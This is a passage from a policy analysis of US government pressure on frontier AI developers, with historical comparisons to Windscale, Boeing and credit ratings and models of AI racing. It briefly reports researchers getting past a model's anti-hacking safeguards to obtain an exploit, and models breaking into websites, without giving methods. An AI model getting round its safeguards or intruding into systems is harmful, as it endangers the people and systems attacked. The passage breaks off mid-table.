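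The order also gives officials a new favour to grant, because they help choose which partners get a model early. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that this part of the May draft would let officials pick winners and losers, since a company outside the chosen group might be less prepared for new cyberattacks. They still supported the draft because they thought the alternative was government access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

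### Export controls on Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either version. The company could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

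The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including rivals' products, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government had not published any evidence to contradict these results, and it lifted the controls on June 30.

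The legal basis was unusual too. In three opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use cloud software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked this power. Lutnick's letter cited the danger from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the restriction covered all foreigners, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

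To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and the models' safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power. Lutnick wrote that his department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

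In this case, government pressure led Anthropic to strengthen a safeguard and commit more resources to safety testing, the opposite of what we would expect if competing for government favour weakened safety. It is uncertain how much safer this made the model. If Anthropic is right that Amazon's technique exposed only routine abilities, its engineers spent over two weeks fixing a minor weakness while defenders had no access to Mythos.

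Such an order could also discourage developers from letting outsiders look for flaws, since Anthropic had lost its two newest products over one report. Anthropic instead invited security researchers to submit new ways round Fable's safeguards, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious such workarounds are. A source told Axios for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that such a scale might have prevented the controls.

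### Did officials single out Anthropic?

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that officials targeted Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody had explained why Anthropic's models needed controls when other models had similar weaknesses. However, the Commerce Department is separate from the Pentagon and had been working with Anthropic on the June 2 order.

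OpenAI soon faced restrictions as well. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners that officials had approved. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI agreed to a request before release, whereas Anthropic received a binding order after its models were in use. That difference could reflect Anthropic's poor standing with officials, but recalling a released model also requires stronger powers than delaying an unreleased one.

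After OpenAI got a wide release, Altman called the process "very productive", while the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Both statements may be accurate, but a company that had just watched a rival lose two products would find it hard to refuse a government request. Sacks had predicted something like this when he argued that voluntary reviews would feel compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein's prediction of case-by-case decisions also came true, since the Commerce Department based its demands on export law rather than the new review process.

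Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeats the company's call for a government power to block dangerous models, but asks for a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Without one, companies have to deal with personalities and politics as well as policy, as Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* observes. This gives them a reason to build good relations with officials even when their models are safe.

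### The FTC's demands

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The companies' models had broken into websites in the previous few months.

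The investigation is some evidence against the idea that donations protect developers. Despite Brockman's large gift to a fund that supports Trump, OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents as Anthropic, whose leaders had criticised the administration. Officials could still treat the two companies differently when they decide what to do with the documents.

Because the inquiry followed real failures, it gives developers a reason to prevent more of them. But according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC also asked for marketing materials, perhaps to compare the companies' promises with their conduct. A developer could respond by keeping its promises more consistently or by making fewer promises.

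FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the AI task force that Trump announced on October 4. Engadget describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. Ferguson can therefore help shape policy with developers while investigating two of them, which may make the companies more reluctant to oppose him.

### An accord without penalties

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies had lunch at the White House and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk for xAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Brockman of OpenAI.

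Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and use. These cover dangers such as biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and to fix any problems.
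3. An independent outside auditor to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

Trump called these commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord sets no penalty for breaking them, and the task force has no announced power to enforce them. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". The four layers also don't include a test that a model must pass before release, so if an auditor reported that a company's controls had failed, the company could still release the model without breaking any of the four commitments.

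On December 3 the administration and the companies set deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders can use these deadlines to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge the auditor's quality because the company chooses and pays it.

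Public pressure may still make the Accord matter, because a company that missed the deadline would look worse than the other five. A company that had no outside auditor before would also have to accept new scrutiny. The most careful signatories may change little, since several developers already have internal safety teams.

The Accord falls well short of the mandatory testing that Amodei had called for. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump ruled out federal regulation, although some industry leaders had asked for it in the preceding weeks. Those leaders had lunch with the president but did not get the rule they wanted. Biden also relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, so presidents of both parties have used this approach, though Biden later added mandatory reporting.

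Signatories are supposed to meet regularly to set standards. This could help them avoid undercutting one another, but Crowell & Moring warns that it may also raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs had already sued several AI companies over their alleged coordination on pacing.

### Capture, agreement or new evidence?

Critics often describe episodes like these as regulatory capture. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and nine information management. The interviews identify ways capture could happen but do not measure how often companies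 succeed.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that companies were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical material. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. If companies were using this tactic, their comments should contain more technical material than other people's. Instead, at equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses.

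Tran and colleagues found little sign of information capture through public comments alone, but note that industry has other advantages, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, also cited legal and government sources much more than individual businesses did, so some firms may leave the detailed argument to them. The study covers the most open part of policymaking, where anyone can submit a comment and others can read it. The public had no such opportunity before Trump cancelled the May signing.

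Tran and colleagues also cite political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule is not captured merely because it matches what one group wants. Officials may already have held the same view. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that industry influence changed the decision and that the result served the companies at the public's expense.

New evidence best explains the administration's turn towards reviewing models. A year earlier, Sacks had accused a "doomer industrial complex" of pursuing its own "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Officials then saw for themselves what Mythos could do, and the NSA used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Their conclusion embarrassed them and displeased some of their industry allies. They also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more companies, which would be odd if Anthropic had captured them. Still,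 Anthropic had decided when to reveal the model and who could try it first, which may have given it influence over the agenda even if its information was accurate.

The cancelled signing looks more like capture, at least in how it happened. The White House had settled on a text, invited guests and briefed the main critic, Sacks, who then spoke to the president privately. The calls probably affected the decision, because Trump had agreed to sign the day before. Sacks may have only reminded Trump of his own long-standing dislike of regulation, which would explain why he was easy to persuade but not why he had agreed to sign. It is less clear whether the public was worse off, because a similar order followed within two weeks and a 30-day review may attract more participants than a 90-day one.

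"Capture by industry" is also too broad a description, because AI companies disagreed about the order. OpenAI backed it, other companies wanted it shortened, and Anthropic wanted stronger powers than either version contained. If access decided the result in May, it favoured particular people over both the public and other developers.

The Accord is harder to classify. Companies promised to police themselves, which fits the experts' fear of weak regulation, but Trump preferred self-policing even when some of the companies asked for more than that. His opposition to regulation explains this better than industry pressure does. If two companies miss the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor and officials investigate only the one that has criticised them, political favour will explain that better than a general preference for light rules.

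## What do arms races and races to the bottom in other fields show?

Frontier developers have competed for Washington's favour for only a few years, and much of the evidence is still classified or redacted. Older rivalries are easier to judge because governments have opened their files and economists have had time to collect data. Five cases are relevant to AI: a fire at a British reactor, a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, two crashes of the same airliner model, inflated credit ratings, and competition between US states over pollution rules. In each case it matters what the rivals wanted, which precaution they weakened, whether competition was the reason, and how closely the situation resembles competition in AI.

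### The Windscale fire

In October 1957 a nuclear reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The fire released radioactive iodine, and the authorities destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. A 1988 government estimate put eventual cancer deaths at about 100, although later studies of people who grew up nearby found no increase in thyroid cancer. The fire ranks 5 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear accidents. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) credits the fire with inspiring later work on safety culture and emergency planning.

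Windscale's two reactors, known as piles, made material for nuclear weapons. Britain had helped the United States build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped the US from sharing nuclear secrets with allies. British governments hoped to win that cooperation back by showing that they could build a hydrogen bomb. Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister in 1957, later called the agreement they sought "the Great Prize". Britain was also short of time, because the Americans and Soviets were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, describes the piles as the bottleneck of the whole British defence programme and the pressure on them as enormous.

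To get more out of the piles, the people in charge made several changes:

- They trimmed the cooling fins on the aluminium cans that held the fuel. Aluminium absorbs neutrons, which the piles needed to make bomb material, so smaller fins meant more output but less cooling.
- They loaded Pile 1 with cartridges of lithium and magnesium to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in bombs, and added enriched uranium to keep the reaction going. The new cartridges burned easily.
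- They enlarged the inside of the cartridges so that each one held more material.
- They ran the core hotter than its designers had intended. This created hot spots in places where the pile had no thermometers, because engineers had positioned the thermometers for the original design.

Technical staff warned about the new fuel and the smaller fins, but their superiors overruled them. When the first production run of tritium went well, managers assumed the extra heat was harmless and began full production.

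The fire started during a procedure meant to make the pile safer. Neutrons gradually store energy in graphite, which made up most of the core, and if that energy escapes suddenly it can overheat the fuel. Operators therefore heated the core from time to time to release the energy slowly. They had doubled how much they ran the pile between releases. On October 7 they began the ninth release. Most of the core seemed to be cooling too early, so the next day they heated it again. A fuel cartridge caught fire, and when the operators turned up the fans to cool the core, the extra air fed the flames.

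Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's nuclear weapons programme, led the inquiry. According to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, his committee spent nine days at the site, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits. It concluded that the main cause was the second heating, which operators had applied "too soon and too rapidly". It also criticised the piles' instruments and the way the organisation divided responsibility. The committee thought a uranium cartridge had probably started the fire, but could not rule out one of the new lithium-magnesium cartridges.

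The public heard less than this. Macmillan told the House of Commons on November 8 that the accident had happened during "a routine maintenance operation", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. He published what he called a "less technical version" of the report. When an MP asked whether an unusual experiment had been under way, Macmillan replied that nobody had been doing any special experiments, civil or military, during the release. His answer may have been accurate, but it left out what the pile had been making and how its managers had altered the pile.

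On the same day, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design for the first time. The United States agreed to share nuclear technology the following July. The full report stayed secret until 1988.

Strong evidence shows that the hurry to build weapons changed what was in the pile and how hot it ran, but the evidence that it caused the fire is weaker. The British also knew too little about the energy stored in graphite, which would have been dangerous even without the hurry. They knew too little partly because they had lost American favour, since the 1946 law had cut them off from the country with the most experience of such reactors. Lowry (2017), drawing on the official historian Lorna Arnold, notes that staff first trimmed the fins in 1950 to meet a pressing timetable. That was years before work on the hydrogen bomb began, so the practice came from the weapons programme in general.

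The same programme also paid for an expensive precaution. Sir John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research, insisted on adding filters to the tops of the chimneys while the chimneys were being built. Colleagues called the filters "Cockcroft's Folly" because of the cost and delay. The filters caught about 95% of the radioactive dust from the fire.

The government's clearest sacrifice for American favour was honesty about the accident. Macmillan feared that the news would harm nuclear relations with the United States, and he had the report censored just as he was negotiating with President Eisenhower. He had other reasons too. According to a memorandum quoted in Hansard's record of a Lords debate that month, publication "would not be in the national interest" because the report described a defence installation. MPs were also worried about exports of British nuclear power stations.

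The Soviet Union hid a worse accident that autumn. A tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak weapons complex in the Urals within two weeks of the Windscale fire, and the authorities evacuated 10,000 people, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Two accidents are too few to prove that the arms race caused either one, but they are consistent with both sides taking more risks than they admitted.

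Windscale differs from AI mainly because the same state ordered the tritium, owned the reactor and investigated the fire. No private company could refuse the work, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and no rival was waiting to replace it. Britain was also seeking the favour of a foreign government, which had not asked anyone to trim the fins. Windscale is more like AI in how the risk grew. Each change was fairly small, and managers took the success of one change as evidence that the next would be safe. A developer that cuts its testing a little with every release could make the same mistake.

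### The missile gap

While Macmillan was negotiating, American politicians grew alarmed about a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have about 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made this "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign.

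The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The mistake was useful to people who wanted money for missiles. The US Air Force, which would operate most of them, consistently gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the Army and Navy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also contributed to the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and before the satellites nobody could easily show that he was bluffing.

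The missile gap is good evidence that a country can race against a lead that does not exist, but poor evidence that such a race weakens safety. The Air Force hurried its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, by designing, testing and deploying it at the same time. Four Atlas launch sites blew up during fuelling exercises in 1963 and 1964. But the Air Force had chosen this method in 1954, before the alarm over the gap began, so the false estimates cannot have been the original reason for it.

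### Does rivalry with China justify less restraint?

People who oppose slowing AI development often argue that China would take the lead. The argument has four steps:

1. The first country to build AI far more capable than people may gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
2. China's government would use that advantage to entrench authoritarian rule, at home and perhaps abroad.
3. American restraint would not stop Chinese developers, so it would mainly change who gets there first.
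4. A lead is good for safety, because a country that is well ahead can afford to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

The fourth step makes the argument much stronger because it appeals even to people who fear AI more than China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* attributes this step to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. He thought it could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

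Some evidence supports the third step. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) until it is safe. Shortly afterwards, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited the plan as a reason to think that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

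Rivals have also been further ahead, or less restrained, than Americans believed. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA still thought the first test would most likely come in 1953. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. These cases count against treating the missile gap as proof that rivals are usually harmless.

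Critics of the argument dispute its facts and also object to the language of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes other countries feel threatened and makes it harder to discuss shared problems calmly. An actual race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and winning it could concentrate great power in the winner's hands. They proposed describing AI instead as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

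Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this conclusion and finds that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The paper also notes that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and would gain from policies that help them compete. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

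This resembles the Air Force's position in the 1950s, but a company can benefit from a claim that is also true. Evidence about China's intentions is limited too, since a government would not announce a secret programme. The American government has cast further doubt on the race by allowing Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That decision is hard to understand if officials believe the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world.

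Even if China is racing, the fourth step holds only if the leader is willing to use up some of its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner assumed this. He also assumed that China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that Washington could then impose its safety rules without unacceptable downsides. The paper adds that American control of superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States. Trump cancelled the May 2026 order because he wanted to keep America's lead over China rather than use some of it up.

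The incentive to race also depends on the size of the lead. In the model that produces the four two-player games mentioned earlier, Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, and the assumption of zero risk favours pausing. In the model, countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level and the winner takes everything. A country far ahead may do best to pause even if its rival keeps racing, provided it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. Advocates of racing therefore weaken their case when they say the United States is comfortably ahead.

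Satellites can't measure AI capabilities the way they could count Soviet missiles, so a false belief about China's progress could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, but not the ones they keep secret. This uncertainty is a reason to gather better evidence before giving up a precaution, but a weak reason to assume that China is or isn't racing.

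When the China argument succeeds, it mostly weakens support for regulation, because it is an argument against common rules that would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. It is a weaker argument for a developer to cut its own safety investment, since a model that is easy to steal or that disobeys its users would not help the United States compete with China.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was racing against the European aircraft maker Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with more efficient engines. The following summer American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for many years, decided to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing dropped the idea of a new airliner and put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. This was quicker and cheaper, and airlines could keep the pilots they had already trained.

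The new engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software acted on false readings and forced two planes into dives their pilots could not stop. The crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

Boeing had weakened several precautions. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. During development, engineers changed MCAS so that it could move the tail's main control surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and some of the officials responsible for approving the plane did not know about the change. Boeing also persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

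Part of Boeing's motive came from a contract with Southwest Airlines, which promised a discount of $1 million on every plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so that requirement could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. The FAA would have been more likely to require the training if Boeing had told it how powerful MCAS had become.

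The regulator, the FAA, had also let Boeing employees approve many parts of the design on its behalf, under a system that Congress had repeatedly encouraged. This saved time, and the engineers knew the plane better than the government did, but the company they were checking paid their salaries. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The House transportation committee published the figure in its 2020 investigation, which blamed the disaster partly on Boeing's hurry to compete with the A320neo.

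The evidence that competition mattered is unusually good, because investigators obtained contracts, messages and internal surveys. But it does not show that competition was enough to cause the crashes. Airbus competed with Boeing for the same customers, and its new plane had no comparable disaster. Even without a competitor, Boeing would have wanted to save money on training. Individual responsibility is also disputed. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

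By January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion, many times what it could have lost on Southwest's discount. This suggests that competitive pressure can lead a company to take risks that are bad for the company itself. Aviation differs from AI, though, in that investigators can usually find the cause of a crash, and regulators can ground every plane of the same type, as they did with the MAX for 20 months in the United States. If a developer's model helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might be unable to trace it to the model, and a recall would come too late.

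American law also requires the FAA to certify an airliner before it carries passengers, but sets no similar condition for an AI model. The companies that signed the White House Accord will therefore be checking themselves with less government supervision than Boeing had.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies sell a check on bonds, grading them by how likely the borrower is to repay. AAA is the highest grade. Until about 1970 investors paid for the ratings, but since then the agencies have mostly charged the companies that issue the bonds. An issuer can hire whichever agency offers the best grade. Government rules made good grades more valuable, because they restricted many banks, insurers and pension funds to highly rated bonds or let them set aside less capital for holding such bonds.

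In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and divided them into slices, from the safest to the riskiest. The three main credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, competed for fees from this fast-growing business. A commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

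Those downgrades could have been honest mistakes, since few people expected house prices to drop across the whole country. Economists have therefore looked for signs that payment or competition changed the grades:

- Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used a change in who paid. In the early 1970s Moody's already charged issuers, while S&P still charged investors and gave lower grades to the same bonds. When S&P began to charge issuers in 1974, its grades rose to about the level of Moody's. They rose most where the fees were likely to be large or the bonds were weak.
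- Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 complex securities made from other debts. A leading agency often adjusted the results of its own model to make the AAA slice larger. After allowing for this and for a looser default standard, they found that the average AAA slice had only the protection appropriate to a BBB grade, the lowest that still counts as investment quality.
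- Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied corporate bonds as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious competitor. Moody's and S&P gave higher grades where Fitch was stronger, and their grades became worse at predicting default.

The first study gives the most convincing evidence about payment, because it compares two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after only one changed how it charged. The third gives the best evidence about competition, although Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. Griffin and Tang's result fits deliberate leniency well, since the adjustments went mainly to securities that looked worse in the model, and those securities later performed badly. But analysts might have sincerely believed the model was too strict.

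Competition between rating agencies had the opposite effect in insurance. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied what happened when S&P began to rate insurance companies, which had previously relied on a single agency, A.M. Best. S&P set a higher standard for each grade, and the stronger insurers paid for its rating to prove that they were better than others with the same grade from A.M. Best. They wanted a strict agency because their customers cared whether they could pay claims. But the banks selling mortgage securities mostly wanted a AAA grade, and so did many buyers, because it satisfied the buyers' regulators.

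Rating agencies are more like AI auditors than AI developers. Under the White House Accord, each developer hires and pays its own auditor, so an auditor known for being strict could lose customers, just as a strict rating agency could. The danger is greater with AI auditors. Anyone could see within a few years whether an AAA bond had defaulted and compare the agencies' records, but an auditor that overlooks a rare catastrophic risk could have a perfect record until the catastrophe happens.

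### US states and pollution rules

The American states give researchers a larger sample than any of these cases. States compete for factories and jobs, and each has some control over its own pollution rules. A governor might relax the rules to attract a company, neighbouring governors might follow, and all their states could end up with dirtier air and no more factories than before.

Economists disagree about whether to expect a race to the bottom. Oates and Schwab showed in 1988 that competing states could choose the right level of environmental protection if residents bore all the pollution and governments could levy suitable taxes, because residents would then weigh jobs against clean air for themselves. But if governments have to tax businesses to raise revenue, they gain more from attracting a factory and may set standards too low.

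Companies do respond to the rules. Greenstone (2002) compared counties that met federal air standards with counties that did not and so faced stricter regulation. Over 15 years, the more strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 manufacturing jobs relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved elsewhere in the country, as a governor trying to attract factories would hope.

Several studies have looked for the effect on state policy, with mixed results:

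| Study | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gerking (2000) | Pollution and spending after President Reagan gave states more control in the 1980s | No sign of a race to the bottom |
| Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) | Companies' pollution-control costs in neighbouring states | States followed strict neighbours upwards, but did not follow lax ones down |
| Millimet (2003) | The same Reagan reforms, with other statistical methods | Spending on pollution control rose by the mid-1980s |
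| Woods (2006) | Enforcement of rules on surface mining | States relaxed enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors' |
| Konisky (2007) | Enforcement of federal air, water and waste laws | States reacted to their competitors, but in both directions |

The studies that found no race to the bottom mostly looked at overall pollution and spending, while Woods looked at enforcement in a single industry. Mining is very important to a few states, which gives them a strong reason to watch one another. Enforcement is also easier to relax quietly than a published standard, because less frequent mine inspections attract little attention, while a governor who proposes weaker pollution limits has to defend them in public.

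A state has less reason to limit pollution that flows to its neighbours. Sigman (2005) studied states that had taken over enforcement of federal water law from Washington, and found that rivers were about 4% more polluted downstream of them, where the water flowed into other states. The states were saving themselves trouble while their neighbours bore the pollution. They were not copying a rival, so this is not strictly a race to the bottom, but the same incentive would make one worse.

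Competition can also raise standards if a large customer insists on them. California has long set stricter limits on car emissions than the federal government. Manufacturers did not want to lose sales there, so they built cleaner cars, which made it easier for other states to adopt the same limits. The US government could similarly raise safety standards for AI by buying only well-tested models.

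Frontier AI is harder to regulate this way for two reasons. Residents can see smog and vote against the governor who allowed it, but they cannot see an untested capability in a model. The federal government also sets minimum standards for air and water across the country, but has no comparable standards for how developers test their models. The studies that found no race to the bottom therefore show how states behave when federal minimums apply, and are weak evidence of what states would do without them.

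### When competition lowers standards

The evidence from these fields suggests that competition is most likely to weaken a precaution under four conditions.

First, other people bear the harm. States protected their own rivers better than their neighbours', and rating agencies did not lose the money that investors lost. The public would likewise bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

Second, whoever awards the prize cannot see the precaution or does not want it. Insurers paid for stricter ratings because their customers valued them, but airlines wanted a plane that needed no extra training. The military similarly has little reason to pay for tests that protect civilians from a developer's public models.

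Third, the prize is large and a small concession could decide who gets it. The British were working against a possible test ban, and Boeing was about to lose one of its main customers. For the largest AI developers, the threat of exclusion resembles these situations more than the prospect of a government contract does.

Fourth, no outside authority enforces a minimum standard. Even where one does, rivals can compete by relaxing whatever it doesn't check, as the states did with mine inspections. AI developers would probably cut time and staff for internal tests, since a customer would notice a missing usage restriction much sooner than a missing week of testing.

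## What would let developers keep safeguards without losing ground?

An outside authority can enforce a minimum standard to stop rivals from undercutting one another on safety, but developers may not always need such an authority. If a disaster would ruin every company, each has a selfish reason to hold back as long as the others do. Two economic models from autumn 2026 examine how much restraint this incentive can produce. Neither includes a government that awards contracts, so both describe commercial competition without the added competition for government favour.

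### Two companies and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that each choose how fast to improve their AI. Speed runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a company can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1, which neither company can affect. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits.

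A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at the smaller rate β as its rival's does. Whether the companies race depends on how the risk of disaster, λ, compares with what they gain from speed:

- If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below this figure, racing together pays better than pacing together.
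- If the leading company slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its own restraint does nothing to slow the rival. When λ is below this higher figure, racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If λ is below 0.5, a promise to pace cannot last, because either company would do better by racing. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, the companies may settle into either racing or pacing. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, as in a stag hunt. If λ is above 1, pacing can last, but the companies would not race permanently, because the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

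Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with λ at 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits, against 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down reduces its earnings by just 1.5%, but a company that cares only about profit would still race.

When safety advances faster, companies give up less growth by waiting for it, which makes restraint more attractive. But if AI is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the leader keeps racing even when the risk is high, because waiting would take too long and its existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime.

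Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Suppose each company sees its rival's progress six months late. With g at 0.5, a company that secretly raced would gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in the companies could shorten it. In the 2013 race model, teams were safest when they knew nobody's capability, but they chose their safety level once and could not respond to what they learned.

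The model assumes that both companies know how great the risk, λ, is. If one puts λ at 0.4 and the other at 1.2, the first will want to race whatever the second does. But the companies in the model count only their own losses from a disaster, and executives who also cared about the public would find it easier to pace.

### One careful developer or a common rule

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* how much a common rule would achieve. The model follows three developers through a dangerous period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses once what share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower development gives safety research more time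 before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

The developers get through this period in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value.

| What the three developers do | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
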